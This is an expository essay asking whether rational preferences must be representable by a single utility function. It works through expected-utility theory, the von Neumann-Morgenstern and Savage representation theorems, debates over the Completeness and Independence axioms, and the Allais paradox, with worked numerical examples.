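# Must Rational Preferences Be Representable by a Single Utility Function?

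## What does it mean to represent preferences by a utility function?

In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy, a rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of an option. She weights each utility by the probability of that result and prefers the option with the higher total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738 to replace the older advice to maximise average winnings in money. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 started instead from an agent's preferences and asked which conditions on them guarantee that suitable numbers exist. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether a rational person has to meet these conditions, partly because it is ambiguous what it means to "have" a utility function.

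### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that philosophers usually take an agent to prefer one option to another when she considers it more desirable or choiceworthy, and to be indifferent when she considers the two equally so. Many economists use "preference" to mean only what the agent chooses or would choose.

Suppose a woman is about to walk to work and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Rain and dry weather are the two states of the world, the features of the situation that she cannot control and is unsure about. Taking the umbrella and leaving it are her acts. Each act leads to a particular outcome in each state:

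| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered |
| Leave the umbrella | wet | dry, free |

An act in this technical sense is such a row, which assigns an outcome to every state. The walker has to judge the probabilities for herself from the look of the sky. In a lottery, the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin or a numbered ticket. The word "gamble" covers both acts and lotteries.

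Say she gives rain a probability of 0.4, and that her utilities are 10 for being dry and free, 7 for being dry and encumbered, and 0 for being wet. The expected utility of an act *f* is

$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where *P(s)* is the probability of state *s* and *u(f(s))* is the utility of the outcome that *f* yields there. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7. Leaving it comes to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. She should take it. The calculation for a lottery is the same, with the known probabilities in place of hers.

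The walker need not be selfish or care only about comfort. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments and bodily cravings, so a soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades can be maximising utility.

### Three claims in one phrase

"She has a utility function" can mean three things. The ordinal claim is that her options can be numbered so that she always prefers the one with the higher number. The expectational claim is that numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that she ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The third claim is psychological. It holds that the numbers also measure something in her, such as how strongly she wants each outcome, and people who accept expected-utility theory disagree about it.

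The ordinal claim is weak, since it holds for any finite set of options that the agent ranks completely (of any two, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitively (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). We can prove this by giving each option a score equal to the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is, so A's score is no lower. If A is strictly better, A's score also counts A itself, which B's does not, so A's score is higher.

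Numbers of this kind record only an order. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk can be given utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or, equally well, the 100, 0 and −8 used as an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Ordinal utilities are therefore useless for averaging. If the walker's 10 for being dry and free is changed to 20, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now averages 12 and beats taking it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto held that economists had no way of measuring more than the order. In the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists went further and argued for dropping numerical magnitudes of utility altogether. If they had been right that there is only an order to find, the advice to "maximise expected utility" would have had no definite content.

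Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found the missing information in preferences over gambles. We can offer the walker a lottery that leaves her dry and free with probability *p* and wet otherwise, and adjust *p* until she is indifferent between the lottery and carrying the umbrella for certain. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, the utility of being dry and encumbered is seven tenths of the way from the utility of being wet to that of being dry and free. So if we assign 0 to being wet and 10 to being dry and free, we must assign 7 to being dry and encumbered.

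This method assumes that she goes by expected utility in order to find her utilities, but it isn't circular, because the assumption can turn out false. Suppose a very cautious walker judges every option by its worst possible outcome, and so carries the umbrella if there is any chance of rain. Her ranking of options is complete and transitive, and we can represent it by giving each option the number of its worst outcome. But no numbers for the three outcomes have averages that yield the same ranking. Suppose wet is 0 and dry-and-free is 1. She likes being dry and encumbered less than being dry and free, so its number must be below 1, say 0.99. A lottery with a 0.995 chance of dry-and-free, and otherwise wet, then has a higher average than carrying the umbrella, yet she still prefers the umbrella. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 does not help, because there is always a probability between that number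 and 1.

So numbers can represent how a person ranks all her options even when she has no utility function in the sense that matters to expected-utility theory. Most of the debate is about this difference, though some critics also attack the ordinal claim by denying that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage proved representation theorems, which show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The cautious walker breaks one of the axioms, and the question is whether that makes her irrational or only unusually careful.

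### Why the scale resembles temperature

The lottery method fixes an agent's utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. If the expected values of *u* represent the agent's preferences over gambles, so do those of *au + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and those of no other function do. The standard comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also uses, is with temperature. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

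This changes the walker's utilities from 10, 7 and 0 to 50, 44.6 and 32. Taking the umbrella now averages 44.6 and leaving it averages 42.8, so the advice is unchanged. The advice can't change, because the transformation multiplies every average by the same positive number and, since the probabilities sum to one, adds the same constant to each.

Ratios of *differences* in utility are the same on either scale, so the step from wet to dry-and-encumbered is still 7/3 times the step from there to dry-and-free. Ratios of the utilities themselves can change, just as 20 and 10 degrees Celsius become 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. We also can't use the numbers to compare utilities between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers may rank Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam and accept exactly the same lotteries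 among them, even though one has dreamed of going to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad of the three.

### Do the numbers measure anything?

Realists about utility think the function corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness. Formalists consider it a convenient summary of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the economist Maurice Allais among the realists, and Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and most contemporary economists among the formalists. Constructivism is a related but separate view about what determines an agent's utilities. Constructivists think preferences *define* these utilities, so no introspective report could correct them.

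One might take this for a dispute without consequences. An example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, suggests otherwise. Alice and Bob would each rather have 50 dollars for certain than toss a fair coin for 100 dollars or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much out of the second 50 dollars as out of the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. If either of them maximises expected utility, then

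$$u(50) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(100),$$

which rearranges to *u*(50) − *u*(0) > *u*(100) − *u*(50). The first 50 dollars must make more difference than the second.

That is a fair description of Alice, but a realist would say it is false of Bob, who has just explained that the two sums matter to him equally. A formalist sees no conflict, because she takes *u* to be only the quantity whose average matches Bob's choices, so his remark about how much he enjoys money is not about *u*.

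Each view has a difficulty. Realists need to argue that choice should follow the *average* strength of desire, because Bob seems to give extra weight to the bad case and it is not obvious what he is doing wrong. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports one such argument by Richard Pettigrew. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much of it she will get. That estimate is the expectation, because Bruno de Finetti showed that any estimate that weights the possibilities differently is less accurate, whatever happens. This argument seems to me too quick for someone like Bob. He can accept that the average is the best estimate but deny that he should consider only an estimate when he chooses.

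If utility is merely constructed from preferences, "maximise expected utility" is no longer advice. Thoma explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already does it, and an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximise. The only requirement left is to satisfy the axioms, so we can criticise Bob only if his *other* preferences don't fit the same utility curve.

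The representation theorems do not settle the matter in the realist's favour, because they show only that an agent can be described as an expected-utility maximiser, and the same preferences can be described in other ways. In the umbrella example, suppose we replace each utility *u* by 2 to the power *u*, so that 10, 7 and 0 become 1,024, 128 and 1. We then combine the new numbers by multiplying instead of adding, with the probabilities as exponents. Taking the umbrella scores 128, and leaving it scores 1,024 to the power 0.6, which is 64. The ranking of all gambles stays the same, but the step up to dry-and-free is now much larger than the step below it, whereas before it was smaller. We cannot tell from her preferences alone which set of numbers, if either, measures the strength of her desires.

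In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) offer realists a way to account for Bob within the theory. They imagine an ideal second good whose value adds to the value of money, and whose amount never affects the agent's attitude to monetary gambles. Riskless trades between money and this good show what each sum is worth to him. They then prove that his utility function must be a second function applied to this riskless value. The second function represents his attitude to risk as such, and it is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a single parameter. Bob's riskless value is a straight line and his second function is curved, while the reverse is true for Alice.

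If this is right, a curved utility function does not by itself imply that extra money matters less and less, and the realist was wrong to treat Bob's single choice as a counterexample. But *u* then no longer measures just how much Bob values money, since it mixes that with something else. The proposal also remains within expected-utility theory, so it does not account for choices like the cautious walker's, which do not follow the average of any numbers attached to the outcomes.

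### Outcomes as whole worlds

"Wet" is too coarse a description of an outcome, because being wet on the way to a job interview is worse than being wet on the way home. Assigning both the same number would misrepresent the walker's preferences. Thoma makes the same complaint about her own example of choosing whether to live on a boat for a year. She had listed storm damage among the outcomes but left out whether she would have enough money. She adopts James Joyce's rule that an outcome needs more detail whenever a further circumstance would change how much the agent likes it. In practice people use coarse descriptions, and Joyce thinks this is reasonable as long as they are justified in believing that the full description would lead to the same choice.

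If we keep adding what matters to the description, it eventually settles everything the agent cares about. The natural limit is a possible world, a complete way things could be. Assigning utilities to worlds takes fewer distinct numbers than it may seem, because worlds that differ only in ways the agent does not care about get the same number. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who cares only about being free from pain and being admired. She needs only four utilities, one for each combination, however many worlds fall under each.

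But a complete description includes more than where the agent ends up. Suppose the walker arrives dry and unencumbered on two mornings. The sky was clear on the first, but on the second she left her umbrella at home despite a 40% chance of rain, and was lucky. Only the second morning involved a gamble, and she may well care about that. The philosopher Paul Weirich, in *Risk’s Place in Decision Rules*, takes an option's outcome to be the whole world that would result, and concludes that the outcome of a gamble includes the risk undertaken as well as the money won or lost.

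On this view, Bob's utility for money need not be curved. He can value each dollar at 1 and having run the risk of the coin toss at −5, however the coin lands. The toss is then worth ½ × (−5) + ½ × 95 = 45, less than the 50 he can have for certain. But the risk is a feature of the whole gamble, since it depends on how the possible results and their probabilities are spread. The formula was supposed to calculate a gamble's value from outcomes that already had values of their own. This raises the question of whether the description of a world may include the risk that was run in reaching it.

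## Which axioms yield a single utility function, and how?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from a fixed list of outcomes, so we can leave open for now whether an outcome's description may include the risk that led to it. The agent compares lotteries over these outcomes. If her preferences obey four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as she does, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

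### The four axioms

Let *L* ≽ *M* mean that the agent finds lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M*, *L* ≻ *M* that she finds it better, and *L* ∼ *M* that she is indifferent. The expression *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* stands for a mixture, a lottery that gives her *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axioms in a modern form that differs slightly from the original:

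| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. | *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L* |
| Transitivity | If *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*. | If *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N* |
| Continuity | Any middling lottery is exactly as good as some mixture of a better and a worse one. | If *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *M* ∼ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* for some *p* from 0 to 1 |
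| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. | For every *p* above 0 and up to 1, *L* ≽ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N* |

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, sums up a closely related axiom as "everything can be traded off if the probabilities are right".

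Independence would be a poor rule for most kinds of mixing. Someone who prefers orange juice to milk would still prefer milk in her coffee. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) make this point about coffee, milk and sugar in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, but they consider the axiom a plausible requirement when the mixing is by chance. The usual reason is that ingredients in a cup affect each other's taste, whereas an agent who holds a chance mixture of *L* and *N* gets only one of them, so it seems that *N* can't make *L* better or worse.

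### The proof

Suppose a raffle for a sold-out concert has three possible results, a front-row seat, a gallery seat and no seat, and Clara likes them in that order. We assign 1 to the front row and 0 to no seat. With any finite list, Completeness and Transitivity guarantee that there is a best and a worst outcome to which we can give these numbers. (If Clara were indifferent between the best and the worst, all outcomes would get the same number and there would be nothing left to prove.)

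Next, we consider lotteries that offer only the front row or no seat, and write [*q*] for the one that gives a front-row seat with probability *q*. We need to show that Clara prefers a higher *q* to a lower one, for example [0.62] to [0.56]. Both lotteries can be run by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. Both give her the front row on tickets 1 to 56 and no seat on tickets 63 to 100. They differ only on tickets 57 to 62, where [0.62] gives her the front row and [0.56] gives her no seat. Independence lets us ignore the tickets on which they agree, so she must prefer [0.62] if she prefers the front row to no seat.

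Continuity implies that, for some *q*, Clara is indifferent between a gallery seat and [*q*]. There is only one such *q*, because she always prefers a higher chance of the front row to a lower one. If *q* is 0.6, we set *u*(gallery) = 0.6.

With these numbers we can predict how she ranks lotteries over all three outcomes, such as these two:

| | Front row | Gallery | No seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
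| Lottery B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Clara is indifferent between the gallery seat and [0.6], so by Independence she is indifferent between lottery A and a new lottery that replaces the gallery seat with [0.6] and keeps the rest of A the same. In the new lottery, she can win the front row directly, with probability 0.2, or through [0.6], with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Her total chance is 0.62, so A ∼ [0.62]. The same substitution in lottery B gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56, so B ∼ [0.56]. Since she prefers [0.62] to [0.56], Transitivity implies that she prefers A to B.

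But 0.62 is also the expected utility of lottery A, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. This is no accident. If a lottery *L* yields outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, we can replace the outcomes one at a time and arrive at

$$L \sim \Big[\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\Big].$$

Clara finds every lottery exactly as good as getting the best outcome with a probability equal to the lottery's expected utility, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. We average utilities because *u*(*x*) is a probability, so we multiply and add as we would to calculate the chance of winning a prize in two draws.

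The calculation relies on an assumption missing from the table of axioms. After the substitution, one of the prizes in lottery A is another lottery, and we treated the two draws as a single draw with the same overall chances. The chapter *Risk* in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, Reduction. Bradley builds it in by defining a lottery as only the probabilities of its final outcomes. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would reject Reduction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it came closer than any of their other assumptions to excluding a taste for gambling itself.

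### What each axiom contributes

If we drop Transitivity, we can't even have ordinal utilities. To represent someone who prefers *L* to *M*, *M* to *N* and *N* to *L*, we would need three numbers, each greater than the next and the last greater than the first, which is impossible. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (1988) studies theories that allow such cycles. They assign each *pair* of lotteries a number that is positive if the agent prefers the first lottery and negative if she prefers the second.

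Without Independence, we lose the averaging. Suppose we keep only the weak requirement that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. Then we can still match every lottery to some [*q*] and use *q* to rank it, but *q* need not be an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. One of the alternatives Fishburn develops, weighted linear utility, ranks lotteries by

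$$V(L) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)\,u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)},$$

where *w* gives each outcome a positive weight. If Clara dreads having no seat and gives it a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, an even chance of the front row or nothing scores 0.5/1.5, or one third, where expected utility would give it a half. When all weights are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility. When they differ, there are in general no numbers whose plain averages produce the same ranking.

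The cautious walker, who judges every option by its worst possible outcome, breaks Continuity. She ranks a lottery between being dry and free and being wet below carrying the umbrella if there is any chance of getting wet, and above it if there is none, so no probability makes her indifferent. She also breaks Independence, because she prefers being dry and free to being dry and encumbered but becomes indifferent if we mix each with the same chance of getting wet. A different agent could violate Continuity alone, for example by ranking lotteries by the chance of survival and using expected income only to break ties. We would need an ordered pair of numbers for each lottery to represent this agent's preferences, because a single real number can't represent both rankings while always putting survival first.

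Finally, suppose Clara's preferences are incomplete. She prefers a gallery seat to [0.55] and prefers [0.65] to a gallery seat, but for the chances in between she neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Then every number from 0.55 to 0.65 is an equally good candidate for the utility of a gallery seat. She still prefers lottery A to lottery B, because A has the higher average whichever number we use. If the range were 0.4 to 0.7, B would have the higher average for some of the numbers, and she would have no preference between A and B either.

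Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) prove in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that this pattern is general. They keep the standard axioms other than completeness and assume that the set of outcomes is mathematically well behaved, as any finite list is. They show that there is then a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set assigns it at least as high an expected utility. McCarthy and colleagues show that even this weaker result fails for some more complicated sets of options without a further axiom.

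### Doubts about Completeness

McCarthy and colleagues report that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether treating Completeness as valid was "appropriate or even convenient". They saw that a theory without the axiom was possible and expected utility in that theory to have many dimensions, but they considered it more complicated and less satisfactory and did not work it out. Aumann (1962) developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought none of the axioms described real people accurately, but he found only Completeness hard to accept even as a norm.

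A patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 years at 70% of full health and one that offers 15 years at 90% may know everything relevant about both and still be unable to say whether she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity only rules out certain combinations of preferences, whereas Completeness requires her to prefer one or be indifferent. It is much less clear that violating Completeness is a mistake than that violating Transitivity is.

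Bradley denies that rationality requires Completeness, and considers why theorists assume it anyway. One reason is that it makes the theorems easier to prove. Another is that some economists equate preference with choice. On their view, the patient has a preference by definition, since she will choose something, even if only by doing nothing. But if preferences are only dispositions to choose, we can't cite them to explain or justify her choice.

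Bradley is more convinced by a third reason, that an agent with no view about some options should be able to form one without giving up the views she already has. Otherwise she risks contradicting herself as she makes up her mind. On this account, Completeness is a tool for finding out which incomplete preferences are coherent: those she could extend to a complete set that obeys the other axioms. This seems right, but it supports only the requirement that preferences can be completed, whereas the theorem assumes that they are complete. Clara's preferences pass the test, but she could complete them in many ways that lead to different utilities for the gallery seat, and the test gives her no reason to pick one.

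### Savage's theorem

Someone who enters a raffle can know her chances of winning, but a walker has to judge the chance of rain for herself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume objective probabilities, like those in the raffle, and derive utilities from preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Suppose we offer the walker a prize and let her choose whether to receive it if it rains or if it stays dry. If she prefers to bet on dry weather, Savage infers that she considers it more probable than rain. To find her probability for rain, we can compare rain with drawing one of the first 40 tickets out of 100. If she doesn't care whether the prize depends on rain or on the draw, and considers each ticket equally likely, her probability for rain is 0.4. Savage assumes that the states can be divided finely enough for such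 comparisons to yield exactly one probability for every event. Once we have her probabilities, we can treat her acts as lotteries and find her utilities much as we found Clara's.

Savage's counterpart of Independence is the sure-thing principle. *The Sure Thing Principle* quotes the example with which he introduced it. A businessman is considering a purchase before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. The formal version concerns acts that partly agree. Take a family with four possible plans for Saturday:

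| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | cinema | picnic |
| Plan 2 | museum | picnic |
| Plan 3 | cinema | swimming |
| Plan 4 | museum | swimming |

Plans 1 and 2 differ only if it rains, and so do plans 3 and 4, and the difference is the same in both pairs. The sure-thing principle requires that a family which prefers plan 1 to plan 2 also prefers plan 3 to plan 4. In symbols, let *f*ₑ*h* be the act that has the same results as *f* if the event *E* occurs and the same results as *h* if it doesn't. Then for all acts *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*,

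$$f_E h \succcurlyeq g_E h \iff f_E j \succcurlyeq g_E j.$$

If the family knew the probability of rain, this would follow from Independence, because plan 1 would be a mixture of cinema and picnic, plan 2 would be a mixture of museum and picnic in the same proportion, and so on.

Bradley points out that the same condition is much less plausible when the columns are not states of the world. If they were Saturday and Sunday, a family that likes variety might prefer the cinema on Saturday if it is going to the museum on Sunday, but the museum on Saturday if it is going to the cinema on Sunday. Both days happen, so what the family does on one can affect how much it enjoys the other. Only one of the two states will occur, and defenders of the sure-thing principle rely on this difference.

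Savage also needs acts that nobody could perform. To compare outcomes, he assumes that for every outcome there is a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. If one of the walker's outcomes is "sheltering from the rain under an umbrella", the matching constant act would have her sheltering from the rain even in states where it stays dry.

Describing outcomes less fully might avoid such absurdities, but Savage also requires that an outcome be equally desirable in every state. Bradley's example is paying for a bus ticket, which is a minor expense in most states but a serious one in a state where an unexpected bill has just arrived. Adding the bill to the description fixes the outcome's value, but the constant act would then have to produce the bill in states where there is none. The problem is worse if outcomes include the risk taken. A constant act carries no risk about which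 outcome the agent gets, so it is hard to see how it could yield "winning 100 dollars on a toss that might have gone the other way".

Later work reduces this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Gaifman and Liu proved essentially the same result in 2018 with only two constant acts, and that Bradley's 2007 work does not assume that every assignment of outcomes to states is an available act. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirabilities to propositions, does not need constant acts. Savage intended his own theory for limited problems. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), he called it "utterly ridiculous" to choose one plan for one's whole life with every contingency in view. He thought we should apply the theory to artificially small worlds, but admitted that he could give no precise criteria for selecting them.

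### What does a representation theorem justify?

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes these theorems as providing the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. The argument is that rational preferences obey the axioms, and anyone whose preferences obey them maximises expected utility, so rational people maximise expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that the second step goes beyond what the theorems prove. If Clara obeys the axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, but that doesn't make the description true, just as describing a cash machine as a hardworking human bank teller doesn't make it one. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that we replace his beliefs and desires with Moriarty's but leave his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities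 and utilities, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

The gap also matters for what we ought to do. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of fine whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. We can represent his behaviour as that of a puritan who maximises expected utility, so the theorem gives us no grounds to criticise him, even though most of us would say he has failed to do what would best satisfy his desires.

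To close the gap, we would need to assume that when an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probabilities and utilities, these are her real degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either unsupported or empty. It is unsupported as a claim about psychology, because real people do not obey the axioms. Many of us would drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. If someone did obey all the axioms, there are many ways her mind could work. If we instead *define* utilities as the numbers in the theorem, "maximise expected utility" is no longer advice, which is the same difficulty the constructivist faces. Von Neumann and Morgenstern came close to accepting such a definition when they wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which it is legitimate to calculate expectations.

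David Christensen tries to do without the assumption, at least for degrees of belief, by adding a norm. If you are more confident of rain than of snow, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on rain to the same prize if it depends on snow. He argues that only the probabilities in the theorem fit your preferences in this way. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many other numbers do. For example, we could replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, and certainty with infinity. Probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4 then become −1, 0 and 2. These numbers put events in the same order, so they satisfy Christensen's norm, but they break every law of probability. Lyle Zynda would reply that the two sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, since only the order is real. But then we could no longer say, as we often need to, that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow.

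A more direct reply appeals to inference to the best explanation. According to the *Notes to Decision Theory*, this seems to favour the view that the expected-utility representation reveals the beliefs and desires behind an agent's preferences. If someone did obey all the axioms, it would be natural to suppose that she weighed her desires by her degrees of belief, and strange to suppose that she had Moriarty's desires and just happened to choose like Holmes. This answers the more far-fetched alternatives, but it helps less against formulas that use the same beliefs and a different scale of desire, as when we replaced the walker's averages with products and got the same ranking. Meacham and Weisberg also note that other theories predict actual people's choices better than expected utility does.

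The best reply is to give up the psychological claim that Clara's desire for a gallery seat has a strength of 0.6, and hold only that her preferences ought to fit together *as if* she were maximising an expectation. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the theorem superfluous, because its conclusion merely repeats the assumption that she ought to obey the axioms. In a logical sense every theorem's conclusion repeats its assumptions, but few people could tell by inspecting four axioms that someone who is indifferent between a gallery seat and a 0.6 chance of the front row is committed to preferring lottery A to lottery B. The proof shows that this single judgement, together with her ranking of the three outcomes, settles her preferences among infinitely many lotteries.

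Savage planned to use his postulates to "police my own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. He compared them with the rules of logic, which are a poor guide to what people believe but a good way to detect inconsistencies. Jones's case doesn't refute this modest view. If Jones judges it better to drink the whisky than to pour it away, he has acted against his own preference, and we can criticise him without measuring his desires. If he does prefer to pour it away, his craving for a drink is not by itself a reason to call him inconsistent.

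If we accept this reply, the theorem can't support the axioms. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concludes that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. His description fits the proof well, since we ranked Clara's lotteries by translating each of them into a chance of the front row. Someone who thinks the translation loses something important will reject the axiom that permits it, usually Independence.

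Some defenders of the axioms argue that people who break them can end up losing money for nothing. Savage relied more on introspection. He imagined someone who makes few mistakes in logic, but whose tastes violate the postulates and who sees no reason to change them. Savage admitted he could not really refute such a person. He could only report that when he found himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt much the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he then had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. That is good evidence for Transitivity if most of us react as he did. Independence and the sure-thing principle need different test cases, and people's reactions to those are much less uniform.

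## Which reasonable-looking choices does expected-utility theory rule out?

The best-known test case for Independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, state it with these prizes:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: $1 million for certain | B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
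| Second choice | C: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A and D. In the first choice they can be sure of a million dollars, and they don't want to take even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. In the second they will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a chance of winning that is only one percentage point lower in exchange for a larger prize.

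### Why no utilities fit Allais's choices

Let *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

$$u_1 > 0.89\,u_1 + 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0,$$

and subtracting 0.89*u*₁ from both sides gives 0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀. If she also prefers D to C, then

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0,$$

and subtracting 0.89*u*₀ gives 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁. The two results contradict each other. The proof works for any three numbers, so it doesn't help to say that she dreads getting nothing and to give *u*₀ a very low value.

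We can see which axiom she breaks by running all four lotteries with the same hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the first 11 tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. On the other 89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If Independence is right, she should ignore those 89 tickets, which makes the two choices identical.

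Savage at first chose A and D. Stefánsson recounts in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that Savage came to regard this as a mistake and brought his choices back into line with his theory. He considered only the first eleven tickets, found that he would rather have the smaller prize for certain, and switched from D to C.

Someone who sticks with A and D can reply that the 89 tickets do matter, because they determine whether she can be certain of $1 million. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) explain her choices by what she would give up to reduce the risk of getting nothing. She would forgo a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million to reduce that risk from 1% to zero, but not from 90% to 89%. Expected-utility theory gives both reductions the same value.

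The usual defence of Independence, that only one of a lottery's outcomes will occur, doesn't quite answer her. She has to choose before the draw, when all the outcomes are still possible, and she cares about the risk profile, the whole spread of outcomes and their probabilities. Some philosophers accept this and add an attitude to risk to the theory, as Buchak does in risk-weighted expected utility. Others keep the axioms and redescribe the outcomes, so that winning nothing in B includes the disappointment of having passed up a sure million.

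People may be attracted to A by something other than its certainty, since it is also the only one of the four lotteries in which they cannot end up with nothing. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and colleagues (2020) found support for an aversion to receiving nothing, and little or no evidence that certainty itself was attractive. By the algebra above, this aversion must be a dislike of lotteries in which receiving nothing is possible, not just a low utility for that outcome.

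Allais also devised what is now called the common ratio problem. In the version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in 1979, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The common answers are the sure $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first answer implies *u*(3,000) > 0.8*u*(4,000). Dividing by four gives 0.25*u*(3,000) > 0.2*u*(4,000), which contradicts the second answer.

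### Refusing a single bet

A contradiction like Allais's requires at least two choices. If someone turns down a single bet, we can usually find a utility function that fits. The philosopher Bengt Hansson objected in 1988 that such a function may fit for the wrong reason. In his story, as Stefánsson and Bradley retell it, a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He declines to exchange it for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he is averse to risk, since the bet would give him one and a half copies on average. The gambler calls this nonsense. He has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and he declines because a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him.

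Expected-utility theory permits his choice. If having no copies has a utility of 0, one copy 10 and three copies 11, the bet has an expected utility of 5.5, which is less than the 10 for one copy. But the theory would assign the same utilities to a collector who would love to have three copies and declines because he hates gambling. The two collectors differ as Alice and Bob did over the coin toss, yet the analyst would call both risk-averse.

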